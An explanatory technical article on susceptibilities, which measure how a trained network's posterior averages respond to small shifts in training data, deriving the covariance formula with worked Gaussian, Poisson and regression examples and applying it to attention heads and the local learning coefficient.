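# Susceptibilities: how trained neural networks respond to small changes in their training data

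## Background: losses, posteriors and the question being asked

A susceptibility is a number that measures how a trained neural network responds to a small change in its training data. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it magnetises in a weak magnetic field. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, adopted the idea for language models. They wanted to know, for example, which parts of a model would change if its training data included a little more legal text, and to find this out without training the model again.

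Retraining would answer the question directly, but every kind of text would need its own run. Two finished runs would also differ for reasons unrelated to legal text, such as their random starting weights. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the response from a single trained model. The paper studies a small network of about 3 million weights trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and estimates how the network would respond to a shift towards each of thirteen parts of that collection. These include GitHub code, patents, Enron emails and FreeLaw, a body of court opinions.

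### Tokens, losses and checkpoints

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and spaces. The model that Baker and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, about a tenth the size of GPT-2's, so it splits rarer words into several tokens. Given the tokens so far (the context, x), the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Its weights, written w, are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities.

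The loss on a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token y that actually came next:

ℓ(w) = −log p(y | x, w)

If the context is "The defendant moved to" and the next token is "dismiss", a model that gives "dismiss" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Low loss means that the model gave the actual next token a high probability.

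Averaging this quantity gives the loss of the model as a whole, and the average can be taken in two ways. The expected loss L(w), also called the population loss, is the average over the distribution q from which the training text is drawn. We can't compute it exactly because we only have samples from q. The empirical loss Lₙ(w) is the average over a dataset of n examples. In the work of Baker and colleagues, each example is a stretch of 1,024 tokens, which yields 1,023 predictions, and the empirical loss averages over all predictions in all stretches.

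The data affect the model through this average. If q′ is a distribution of legal text, a slightly more legal training mixture is

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

with h close to zero; h = 0.01 means that one example in a hundred now comes from q′. Such a reweighting is a data perturbation, and q′ is the probe distribution. The expected loss shifts in the same proportion, to (1 − h) times the old loss plus h times the loss on legal text. Weights that do well on court opinions now score slightly better than before, relative to weights that do badly on them.

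At each training step, an algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of text and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints of their model, from the random weights at step 0 to step 49,900. The symbol w* denotes the weights at the checkpoint under study.

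### Attention heads and the induction circuit

The question is about the components of a model. A component is any subset of the weights that one chooses to study separately. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every position in the text, a head calculates how relevant the current and earlier positions are, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to what the network has stored at that position. The model in *Structural Inference* has two layers of eight heads each, and these sixteen heads are the components studied here. It lacks the feedforward layers that most transformers also have. The label 1:6 means head 6 of layer 1, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

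Heads can work together. The best-known case is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. For example, a transcript might contain the sentences "Counsel for Okonedo objected. The judge asked Okonedo to sit", and the vocabulary might split the name into "Okon" and "edo". The pair is rare in ordinary English, so when "Okon" appears for the second time, the main reason to expect "edo" is that it followed "Okon" in the earlier sentence.

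The circuit predicts the repeat of "Okon edo" in two steps. A previous-token head in layer 0 stores, at each position, information about the token just before it, so the position of the first "edo" records that "Okon" preceded it. When the text reaches the second "Okon", an induction head in layer 1 matches the current token against these records, gives high weight to the position of the first "edo", and raises the probability that "edo" comes next. The induction head cannot do this without information from the previous-token head, which is why researchers call the two together a circuit.

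Baker and colleagues define the matching pattern in text as a sequence u v … u v in which v follows u no more than 5% of the time in general. They also exclude very common tokens such as "the" and the comma. Without these conditions, pairs like "of the" would count as induction, although a model could predict them from frequency alone. An earlier study of the same model by George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and others had already identified 1:6 and 1:7 as the induction heads, 0:1 and 0:4 as the previous-token heads, and 0:5, which attends to the current token, as part of the circuit. The new method's results can be checked against these assignments, though the two studies share some authors.

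### Why average over many weight settings

A training run ends at one setting of the weights, but many other settings would predict the text almost equally well. Bayesian statistics handles this by giving every setting a probability. It starts from a prior, φ(w), which is a probability distribution over weights before any data come in. The data then favour settings with low loss:

p(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβ L(w))

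The result is the posterior. The inverse temperature β sets how severely the posterior penalises a poor fit. The formula depends on n and β only through their product nβ. Suppose two settings have the same prior probability and their losses differ by 0.01. At nβ = 30, the value Baker and colleagues used, the better setting is about 1.35 times as probable as the worse one. At nβ = 1,000, it is about 22,000 times as probable. At nβ = 0, the data have no effect, so the posterior equals the prior.

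If we replace L with the empirical loss Lₙ and set β = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Lₙ is the average negative log-probability of the n observed examples, so exp(−nLₙ(w)) is the likelihood of the data, the product of the probabilities the model gave to those examples. Other values of β raise the likelihood to the power β. The theory of susceptibilities uses the population posterior, built from L, because L changes smoothly as the training mixture changes. Calculations have to use the empirical posterior, built from Lₙ.

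A quantity's posterior average can be informative even when its value at the trained weights is not. For example, Baker and colleagues let the weights of one head vary, hold all other weights at their trained values, and record the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). At the trained weights this difference is zero by definition, for every head and any data. Its posterior average depends on how the loss rises as the head's weights move away from w*. That average is closely related to the local learning coefficient, a measure of how flat the loss surface is around a given point. Any function of the weights that one averages in this way is an observable.

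Reward models are networks that score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human judgement, and some favour long answers regardless of content. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, associate such a bias with how the model computes its score, and they argue that this internal structure affects the shape of the loss surface around the trained weights. A posterior average is sensitive to that shape, unlike the loss at the single point w*. They present this link between structure and shape as their perspective. It remains an assumption of the whole programme, because the definition of a susceptibility does not guarantee that the shape of the surface corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a mechanism.

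Their other reason is practical. The posterior has an explicit formula that includes the data distribution, so one can differentiate a posterior average with respect to h. There is no such formula for the end point of many thousands of noisy training steps. The susceptibility of an observable is the derivative of its posterior average at h = 0, divided by nβ. It equals minus a covariance under the unperturbed posterior, so one can estimate it by sampling weights near the trained model, without training on the legal mixture.

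Training algorithms do not draw weights from a posterior, so a result about posterior averages does not automatically describe what a training run would do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they care about particular checkpoints, not the full range of weights a Bayesian would consider, and they restrict the posterior to the neighbourhood of w*. The theory also treats w* as a local minimum of the expected loss. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, an introduction to the subject, Elliott and Murfet (2026) concede that a real checkpoint only approximates such a minimum, and add that related applications of the theory to neural networks have the same gap.

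The experiments in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) disturb the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, and then track what the network does as training continues. A susceptibility, by contrast, is an expectation under a localised posterior. The method has no second, independent continuation of training against which to check whether the response is reproducible. A susceptibility to legal text therefore describes how an average over plausible weights would shift. Experiments would be needed to tell whether a network actually retrained on more court opinions would shift in the same way.

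### Where the method came from, and who works on it

The mathematics comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives each configuration of a system a probability proportional to exp(−βH), with H the energy and β the inverse temperature. Replacing configurations with weights and βH with nβL gives the posterior, up to the prior. A change in the data then corresponds to an external field.

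Elliott and Murfet illustrate the physics with the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down, with lower energy when neighbours agree. At high temperature the spins point at random and the average magnetisation is near zero. Once the inverse temperature β rises above about 0.44, most spins line up. A physicist can detect this change from the magnetisation without inspecting individual spins. Physicists also learn about a material's internal organisation by applying a weak field and measuring how such averages respond. Ryogo Kubo's 1966 account of the link between response and spontaneous fluctuation is the standard reference, and the susceptibility papers cite it.

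Statisticians reached the same identity by a different route. A Bayesian analyst can measure how much a conclusion depends on one observation by giving that observation slightly more weight and calculating how the posterior average changes. Elliott and Murfet trace this method to Paul Gustafson's 1996 work on the local sensitivity of posterior expectations, and to later papers by Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Yukito Iba. Baker and colleagues added observables tied to particular components of a network, and perturbations towards arbitrary distributions of text.

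The third source is singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe. *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to cover deep neural networks. Textbook approximations assume that the loss surface is bowl-shaped around its minimum, so that any movement away from the bottom raises the loss. Neural networks usually have directions in which the weights can move with almost no change in the loss, and Watanabe's theory describes how the posterior behaves in that case. His results concern Bayesian learning. Their extension to networks trained by gradient methods is a proposal with some empirical support, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

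Most of the research on susceptibilities comes from Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit. Its founders are Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, according to Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Embryology of AI*. *Structural Inference* has four authors, all of whom worked there, as did Elliott and Murfet when they wrote their introduction. In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, formed a new nonprofit called Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. Two weeks after the launch, its chief founder, Irving, announced that the name had changed to Resolution, and recent papers list that affiliation.

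This concentration is a reason to give the evidence less weight. Baker and colleagues took their model, sampling settings and knowledge of the induction circuit from earlier papers with overlapping authors, so an error shared by those papers could also affect the newer results. Hitchcock and colleagues come closest to an outside application. They used susceptibilities on networks that learned from simulated physical systems, with co-authors at the University of Melbourne, Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Rohan Hitchcock, the first author, did the work at Melbourne and CSIRO and has since moved to Resolution.

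## Why the response equals a covariance

The calculation that turns a susceptibility into a covariance is short, and it makes almost no assumptions about the network.

### The derivation

Write L_q′(w) for the expected loss on the probe distribution q′. The expected loss on the mixture q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′ is then

L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h L_q′(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), with ΔL(w) = L_q′(w) − L(w)

The loss gap ΔL(w) measures how much worse the weights w do on probe text than on training text. With t for the product nβ, the posterior for the perturbed data is

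p_h(w) = φ(w) exp(−tL(w) − thΔL(w)) / Z(h)

Here Z(h) is the integral of the numerator over all weights, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Let A(w) be an observable and ⟨A⟩_h its average under p_h. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility of A to the probe q′ as

χ = (1/t) × d⟨A⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

The average is a ratio, N(h)/Z(h), where N(h) is the same integral as Z(h) with an extra factor A(w) inside. The variable h appears only in the exponent, so differentiating either integral brings down a factor −tΔL(w). If angle brackets without a subscript stand for averages under the original posterior, then at h = 0

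N′(0) = −t Z(0) ⟨A ΔL⟩ and Z′(0) = −t Z(0) ⟨ΔL⟩

The quotient rule combines them:

d⟨A⟩_h/dh = −t⟨A ΔL⟩ + t⟨A⟩⟨ΔL⟩ = −t Cov[A, ΔL]

Dividing by t gives the result:

χ = −Cov[A, L_q′ − L]

Mixing in legal text multiplies the probability of each weight setting w by exp(−thΔL(w)), before normalisation, so settings that do relatively well on legal text become more probable. If A tends to be high at those settings, its average rises and the susceptibility is positive. The covariance measures that tendency under the unperturbed posterior, so one set of weight samples can serve for many probes. Each new probe only requires computing a new loss at the same weights.

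The derivation requires the integrals to be finite and smooth in h. Baker and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the weights range over a closed and bounded region and that the model gives every continuation a positive probability. The derivation does not require w* to be a minimum of the loss, the minimum to be unique, or the number of examples to be large. This matters for neural networks, whose loss surfaces have many flat directions.

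The result also depends on q′ only through the difference q′ − q, and is linear in it. Elliott and Murfet point out that one can therefore compute a susceptibility even for a direction that no real dataset could follow because it would make some probabilities negative. An example is removing a kind of text that the training data never contained.

A derivative describes only small changes. For larger h, the exact average is ⟨A exp(−thΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−thΔL)⟩, and the linear prediction is a reliable approximation when t × h × (the standard deviation of ΔL) is well below 1.

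### A worked example: the mean of a Gaussian

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts that observations y follow a Gaussian with mean w and variance 1. The training distribution q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the probe distribution q′ is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The prior is flat and t = 100.

The loss on one observation is (y − w)²/2 plus a constant. Averaging over q and over q′ gives, up to the same constant,

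L(w) = w²/2 and L_q′(w) = (w − 2)²/2, so ΔL(w) = 2 − 2w

The original posterior is proportional to exp(−50w²), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01.

We can find the response of the average weight directly, because the perturbed posterior is easy to write down. The loss on the mixture is (w − 2h)²/2 plus a constant, so the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2h and variance 0.01. The mean moves at rate 2, and dividing by t = 100 gives a susceptibility of 0.02. The covariance formula gives the same number without the perturbed posterior:

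−Cov[w, 2 − 2w] = 2 Var[w] = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02

If the observable is instead the excess loss, L(w) − L(0) = w²/2, the formula gives −Cov[w²/2, 2 − 2w] = Cov[w², w]. Under the original posterior w and −w are equally probable, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the susceptibility is 0. Under the perturbed posterior the average excess loss is (0.01 + 4h²)/2 = 0.005 + 2h². Its slope at h = 0 is zero, as the formula predicts, but by h = 0.05 the average has doubled from 0.005 to 0.010. The standard deviation of ΔL is 0.2 here, so h = 0.05 is also where t × h × 0.2 reaches 1 and the linear prediction stops being reliable.

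The cancellation depends on the symmetry of this loss, which rises equally fast on both sides of its minimum. If the loss were lopsided, the excess loss would generally respond at first order too.

### One token at a time

A probe distribution can be as narrow as a single token y in a single context x. The loss under such a probe is just the loss on that token, ℓ_xy(w), so the formula becomes

χ_xy = −Cov[A, ℓ_xy − L]

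This is the per-token susceptibility χ_xy. Because covariance is linear, we can average χ_xy over tokens by averaging ℓ_xy inside the covariance. For tokens drawn from q, ℓ_xy averages to L, so the second argument becomes L − L = 0 and the per-token susceptibilities average to zero. For tokens drawn from q′, ℓ_xy averages to L_q′, and the result is −Cov[A, L_q′ − L], the susceptibility to the whole probe.

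In the Gaussian example, the per-observation loss differs from L by −yw plus terms that don't depend on w, so the susceptibility of the weight to an observation y is y × 0.01. The average of y is 0 under q and 2 under q′, so the average susceptibility is 0 under q and 0.02 under q′, as expected.

Subtracting L inside the covariance makes these values a response to a change in the mix of data, with the total amount of data held fixed. Without the subtraction, upweighting any observation would also slightly increase the amount of data. For the excess loss in the Gaussian example, the unsubtracted formula gives −0.00005 for every y, because extra data narrow the posterior whatever their value, while subtracting L gives 0. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, call the subtraction a choice of gauge, a physics term for a convention that doesn't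 affect the measurable result. The response to a whole probe is the same either way if tokens are weighted by q′ − q, which sums to zero.

Baker and colleagues checked the averaging rule on their two-layer model. For each attention head and each dataset, they estimated the susceptibility directly, using a mixture that took a tenth of its text from the dataset. They also averaged the per-token values over the dataset's tokens. These averages should be ten times as large as the direct estimates, because the mixture moved only a tenth of the way towards the dataset. The fitted line had a slope of 9.794, and the correlation was 0.958.

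Individual cases matched less closely. On a collection of GitHub code, rescaled averages over about 163,000 tokens gave 0.016 for head 0:0, within the range of 0.01 to 0.02 that the authors read from the direct estimates. For head 0:1 they gave −0.040, while the direct estimates lay between −0.05 and −0.06. The comparison supports using per-token values to explain differences between heads, but it can't detect errors common to both estimates, which relied on the same method of sampling weights.

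### The correspondence with a magnet

Physicists know the identity as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Suppose a magnet has energy H(w), where w now lists the directions of its spins. An external field of strength h changes the energy to H(w) − hM(w), where M is the magnetisation, the sum of all the spins. The steps above apply with −M in place of ΔL, so the magnetisation responds at the rate β Cov[M, M], which is β times its variance. For example, a single isolated spin that takes the values +1 and −1 has average tanh(βh) in a field h. The slope of this average at h = 0 is β, which agrees with the formula because the spin's variance without a field is 1.

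| Magnet | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| Configuration of spins | Setting of the weights |
| Energy H(w) | Expected loss L(w) |
| Inverse temperature β | t = nβ |
| Boltzmann distribution, exp(−βH) | Population posterior, φ(w) exp(−tL) |
| External field of strength h | Data perturbation: a share h of probe text |
| Term that the field adds to the energy: −hM | Term that the mixture adds to the loss: h(L_q′ − L) |
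| Magnetisation M | Observable A |
| Response β Cov[M, M] | Response −t Cov[A, L_q′ − L]; dividing by t gives χ |
| Positive in a paramagnet, whose spins align with the field; negative in a diamagnet, whose induced currents oppose it | Positive if the average of A rises as probe text enters the mixture; negative if it falls |

The correspondence is mathematically exact because both distributions are exponentials of a function of the state, and in each case the perturbation adds a small term to that function. The prior is an additional factor that stays the same throughout the derivation.

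The comparison with magnets is looser for signs. A variance cannot be negative, so a magnet whose energy changes only through the term −hM must be a paramagnet. To include diamagnets in their comparison, Baker and colleagues also let the energy H itself depend on the field. A network can have a negative susceptibility without this change, because the observable and the loss gap are usually different functions of the weights, and their covariance can have either sign.

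The choice A = −ΔL, the advantage on probe text over training text, is the closest counterpart of a magnetisation responding to its own field. Its susceptibility is the variance of ΔL, which is 0.04 in the Gaussian example. Because a variance is never negative, mixing in probe text never lowers the posterior's average advantage on that text.

Other parts of the analogy are only suggestive. A magnet in contact with its surroundings settles into the Boltzmann distribution by itself, at a temperature that a thermometer can measure. Training a network involves no such temperature, and the researcher chooses t. *A Thermodynamic Structure of Asymptotic Inference* (2026) derives a balance law and a counterpart of the third law of thermodynamics for statistical inference, but it also notes that inference does not itself describe thermal interactions.

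Baker and colleagues also borrow the inference from responses to internal structure. They use a definition from condensed matter physics, in which internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses to outside perturbations. One way to test this idea is with simulated magnets, because their layout is known in advance.

### Earlier uses of the identity

The physics version goes back at least to a 1957 paper by Kubo, nine years before his standard account of it. In statistics, Frank Hampel's 1974 influence curve measures how much an estimate changes when a small fraction of the data comes from a different distribution, and the mixture q_h is a perturbation of the same kind.

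If ρᵢ is the weight on observation i in a fixed dataset, normally 1, the Bayesian version reads

d⟨A⟩/dρᵢ = −β Cov[A, ℓᵢ]

The covariance is under the empirical posterior, and the formula is exact for any finite dataset. Elliott and Murfet's primer credits it to Gustafson, while their companion paper on estimators cites him for derivatives with respect to changes in the prior. The two calculations are almost the same, because multiplying the prior by exp(hg(w)) adds a term to the exponent, as extra data do. The derivative of the posterior expectation of A with respect to h, at h = 0, is then Cov[A, g].

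In 2018, Giordano, Broderick and Michael Jordan used the identity in the opposite direction, to compute covariances from responses. They used mean-field variational Bayes, a fast approximation to the posterior that systematically underestimates variances. Its averages are often more accurate than its variances, so they differentiated the averages with respect to a perturbation to obtain corrected covariances. Later, Giordano and Broderick, and separately Iba, used posterior covariances to assess how much a Bayesian estimate would vary from one dataset to another.

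Thermodynamic interpretations of inference also came before the work on neural networks. Baker and colleagues cite two of them when they describe a network as a Bayesian statistical mechanical system. Balasubramanian's *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, from the 1990s, treats a space of probability distributions as physicists treat a space of configurations. The second is LaMont and Wiggins's *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017). It cites both Watanabe's 2009 book on singular learning theory and a standard physics textbook, some years before *Structural Inference* combined these subjects with the study of attention heads.

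### An observable for one component

The covariance formula works for any observable, so the choice of observable determines what one learns. To study one attention head, Baker and colleagues split the weights into v, those inside the head, and u, all the others, with trained values v* and u*. Their component observable is

A_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)]

The first factor is a Dirac delta, an idealised spike that is zero everywhere except at u = u* and has a total area of 1. The second is the excess loss. Inside an integral over all weights, the delta discards every setting in which a weight outside the head has moved, leaving an integral over the head's own weights with the rest of the network frozen.

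The average of this observable is a product of two numbers:

⟨A_C⟩ = ρ_C × ⟨L − L(w*)⟩_C

Here ⟨ ⟩_C is an average in which only the head's weights vary, and ρ_C is the posterior density of the other weights at their trained values, u = u*. Suppose a model has one weight u outside the head and one weight v inside it, with loss (u² + v²)/2, trained values of 0, and t = 100. The density of u at 0 is about 3.99 and the average of v²/2 is 0.005, so their product is about 0.02. With a thousand such weights outside the head, the density would have about 600 digits.

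Nobody estimates ρ_C for a real network. The published susceptibilities leave it out, which gives

χ_C = −(⟨K ΔL⟩_C − ⟨K⟩_C ⟨ΔL⟩), with K(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

Elliott and Murfet call this the renormalised susceptibility. The missing factor is the same for all tokens and all probes, so it does not affect the pattern of one head's responses. But it differs between heads, so their raw magnitudes are hard to compare. Dividing each head's values by their standard deviation across tokens cancels the factor.

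In the formula, two of the averages freeze the rest of the network, but the last one, ⟨ΔL⟩, lets every weight vary. We can rewrite the expression to separate the two effects:

χ_C = −Cov_C[K, ΔL] − ⟨K⟩_C (⟨ΔL⟩_C − ⟨ΔL⟩)

The first term is an ordinary covariance in which only the head's weights vary. The second term appears because new data also change how much probability the posterior gives to the trained values of the other weights. So a head's susceptibility contains some information about the rest of the network, and the average ⟨ΔL⟩ in the second term is the same for every head.

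Baker and colleagues chose the excess loss because t times its average over the head's weights estimates that head's local learning coefficient. They describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of this coefficient as the data shift. This description is approximate because A_C keeps the original loss, whereas changing the training data would also change the loss inside the observable. The full rate of change would include another term, the average of ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*) over the head's weights. Their argument for the link between the susceptibility and the coefficient, however, lets the observable vary with h.

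### Comparing responses to different probes

The magnitude of a susceptibility depends on the probe as well as on the network. In the Gaussian example, moving the probe's mean from 2 to 4 doubles the loss gap's dependence on w and raises the weight's susceptibility from 0.02 to 0.04, while the posterior stays the same. A probe made of nine parts q and one part q′, with the mean of q′ at 2, gives a susceptibility of 0.002, although it shifts the data in the same direction as q′.

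This is because h has no natural unit. Mixing in 1% of the probe's text is a small change if the probe resembles the training data and a larger one if it does not. Baker and colleagues show that rescaling h by a constant multiplies the susceptibility by a constant, and they advise against reading much into comparisons of magnitude across different probes. In their own estimates, they replaced each probe with a mixture that took a tenth of its text from the probe, because they were concerned that w* might not be near a minimum of the loss on a very different distribution. They did not divide by 0.1 afterwards, which in the exact formula only makes every susceptibility ten times smaller.

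For a fixed probe, the constant is the same for every head, so it doesn't change the signs or relative sizes of the heads' responses. Per-token values share a convention, which the averaging rule relies on: each describes moving the same share of probability onto one token. Still, a head whose response to patents is twice its response to Wikipedia need not be more specialised in patents, because patents may be further from the training distribution.

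## What determines the size of a susceptibility

A susceptibility is a covariance between an observable and a loss gap, so its size cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations under the posterior. Each standard deviation depends on how widely the posterior spreads and how fast the observable or loss gap changes over that spread. The posterior spreads furthest in directions where the loss rises slowly, so the shape of the loss surface around w* affects the susceptibility.

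### When the loss surface is a bowl

Suppose that the loss has a single minimum, w*, and curves upwards from it in every direction. Statisticians call such a model regular. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*, describes the curvature, and here it is positive-definite, which means that the curvature is positive in every direction. For large t, the posterior concentrates so close to w* that the loss is nearly quadratic:

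L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The posterior is then nearly Gaussian, with covariance matrix H⁻¹/t. The Laplace expansion adds corrections to this approximation in powers of 1/t.

Smooth observables are nearly linear over so small a region, so at leading order only their gradients at w* matter. For two observables A and B,

Cov[A, B] = ∇Aᵀ H⁻¹ ∇B / t + terms of order 1/t²

In the earlier Gaussian example, the weight w has gradient 1, the loss gap 2 − 2w has gradient −2, H is 1 and t is 100. The formula gives a covariance of −0.02 and therefore a susceptibility of 0.02, as before.

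If we choose coordinates along the axes of the bowl, with curvature aᵢ in direction i, the leading term becomes a sum in which direction i has weight 1/aᵢ. A direction with curvature 1 therefore counts a hundred times as much as one with curvature 100 if the slopes of A and B are the same in both. Elliott and Murfet explain that, in a flat direction, the model can change its prediction on one example without raising its overall loss much. An example whose loss varies in such a direction has a large susceptibility. If its loss varies only in steep directions, its susceptibility is small because the posterior hardly shifts in those directions.

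Up to the factor 1/t, this leading term is the classical influence function, which statisticians compute by inverting the Hessian.

### Why the excess loss responds more weakly

The leading term is zero for the excess loss K = L − L(w*), the observable used in the published results on attention heads. K has its minimum at w*, so its gradient there is zero, and the remaining response is of order 1/t².

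We can find it by treating t as a variable. Differentiating the average of B with respect to t, by the same steps that gave the susceptibility formula, yields

Cov[L, B] = −d⟨B⟩/dt

The excess loss K differs from L by a constant, so Cov[K, B] equals Cov[L, B]. Cov[K, B] is therefore the rate at which the average of B falls as the posterior tightens.

The case L = aw²/2 and B = bw²/2 with a flat prior provides a simple check of the identity. Here w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(at), so ⟨B⟩ = b/(2at), and minus its derivative with respect to t is b/(2at²). The covariance of L and B is ab/4 times the variance of w², which is 2/(at)², so it also equals b/(2at²).

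A general loss is not exactly quadratic, and its third derivative matters at this order. For one weight, let a and c be the second and third derivatives of L at w*, and let g and b be the slope and curvature there of the loss on one token. With a flat prior, the susceptibility of the excess loss to that token is

χ_xy ≈ −(1/2t²) × [(b − a)/a − gc/a²]

Elliott and Murfet derive the version for many weights by summing over diagrams, a method from physics. The formula has a curvature term, (b − a)/a, and a slope term, gc/a², and a simple model can isolate each one.

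To illustrate the slope term, suppose a model predicts how many emails arrive in an hour, using a Poisson distribution with log-rate w. The true average is one email. Up to constants, the loss on a count y is e^w − yw, so L is e^w − w, with its minimum at w = 0 and a = c = 1. The loss has the same curvature for every count, so the curvature term is zero, and the slope is g = 1 − y. At t = 100, the susceptibility of w to a count of 3 is about 0.02, while that of the excess loss is about −0.0001. Extra weight on a high count moves the posterior towards larger w, where the loss curves more sharply, so the posterior narrows and the average excess loss falls.

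A linear regression can illustrate the curvature term. Suppose it predicts y as xw, the true value of w is 0, and x² averages 1. L is quadratic, so c = 0, but the loss on one example has curvature x². At t = 100, the susceptibility is −0.00015 for an example with x = 2 and +0.00005 for one with x = 0.

Patterned susceptibilities alone cannot show that the loss surface departs from a quadratic bowl, because the regression example has them and its third derivatives are zero. This weakens an inference by Elliott and Murfet, who took the patterned susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues measured as direct evidence of non-zero third derivatives. They set the curvature term aside because it averages to zero over the training distribution, but it does not vanish for a single token or for a group of tokens that share a pattern.

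### Flat directions

Some minima have directions with no curvature. The simplest example is L = w⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at w = 0. The leading formula would require dividing by zero, but the covariance remains finite. With a flat prior, the two losses compare as follows.

| | L = w²/2 | L = w⁴/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of w at t = 100 | 0.01 | 0.068 |
| Variance of w at t = 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0068 |
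| How the variance shrinks | 1/t | 0.68/√t |
| Cov[K, w²/2] at t = 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00017 |
| t × average excess loss | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The variance of w is about seven times larger for the quartic loss than for the quadratic loss at t = 100, and 68 times larger at t = 10,000. This ratio grows with more data, so a response through a degenerate direction dominates when t is large.

Neural networks are degenerate, meaning that many weight settings produce the same predictions. In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) identifies two sources of flat directions, which are weight changes that leave the predictions the same, in a two-layer network. Rescaling the weights into a hidden unit can be offset by rescaling the weights out of it. A redundant unit, whose outgoing weight is zero, can have any incoming weights. Attention heads have similar freedom because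 a head multiplies a value matrix by an output matrix, so an invertible change to one can be offset by the inverse change to the other.

Exact symmetries of this kind add no variation of their own to a susceptibility, because they leave the model's predictions unchanged, and the excess loss and the loss on each token depend only on those predictions. The directions in weight space that matter are those that barely change the average loss but do change the losses on individual tokens. For example, a small change to the weights might make the model slightly better at court opinions and slightly worse at code.

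### The local learning coefficient

In place of the Hessian, singular learning theory measures how much room there is near a minimum. Take a small ball around w*, and let V(ε) be the prior volume of the weights in it whose loss is within ε of L(w*). In the definition that Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, use,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε approaches 0

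The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in simple cases. For L = w²/2, the allowed weights form an interval of half-width √(2ε), so λ is 1/2. For L = w⁴/4, the half-width is (4ε)^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing ε a hundredfold shrinks the first interval by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of about 3. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, and a degenerate one can have a much smaller λ.

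Watanabe proved that λ also affects a neighbourhood's posterior probability. At β = 1, the negative logarithm of a neighbourhood's unnormalised probability is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ log n. If two neighbourhoods fit the data equally well but their values of λ differ by 1, the one with the lower λ is about n times as probable.

Measuring volumes in millions of dimensions is impractical, so researchers use another of Watanabe's theorems: t times the average excess loss approaches λ as t grows. The last row of the table shows this for one weight. The usual estimator is

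λ̂ = t × (⟨Lₙ⟩ − Lₙ(w*))

where the average is under an empirical posterior confined near w*. Letting only one head's weights vary gives that head's own coefficient.

The confinement affects the size of a susceptibility. Baker and colleagues use a Gaussian pull towards w* of strength γ = 300, which affects the posterior as if the loss had an extra curvature of γ/t in every direction. With their t = 30, the extra curvature is 10, so a direction with curvature a contributes ½ × a/(a + 10) to λ̂ instead of ½. The quadratic loss in the table, with a = 1, would contribute about 0.045, and the quartic loss almost nothing. The variance of w would be 0.0030 for the quadratic loss and 0.0033 for the quartic, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the estimates. At these settings, a susceptibility mainly reflects which directions have a curvature that is large compared with 10, and it contains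 little information about the exact form of the loss in flatter directions.

### In what sense the susceptibility is a rate of change

The susceptibility differs from the rate of change of the LLC because its observable keeps the original loss when the data change. The difference is easiest to calculate if we let all the weights vary. Estimating the coefficient with the perturbed loss at every h, and differentiating at h = 0, gives

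(1/t²) dλ̂/dh = χ + (1/t) ⟨ΔL − ΔL(w*)⟩

The last term is the average amount by which the loss gap rises as the weights move away from w*. In the regression example, it equals (b − a)/(2at²), which exactly cancels the susceptibility. The regression's LLC is 1/2 for any inputs, so its rate of change is zero even though the susceptibility is not. The same cancellation occurs at leading order in every regular model.

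In a degenerate model, a probe can change the learning coefficient itself. Suppose that L = w⁴/4 and that a probe adds the loss gap w²/2. At t = 100, the susceptibility is −0.00017 and the average loss gap divided by t is +0.00034. Their sum is positive, so λ̂ rises, at a rate of about 1.7 per unit of h, although the susceptibility is negative. The probe adds curvature to a flat direction, which confines w more tightly and lowers the average of the original excess loss, while the learning coefficient rises from 1/4 towards 1/2. As t grows, this rise happens over a smaller range of h, so the linear prediction holds only for smaller perturbations.

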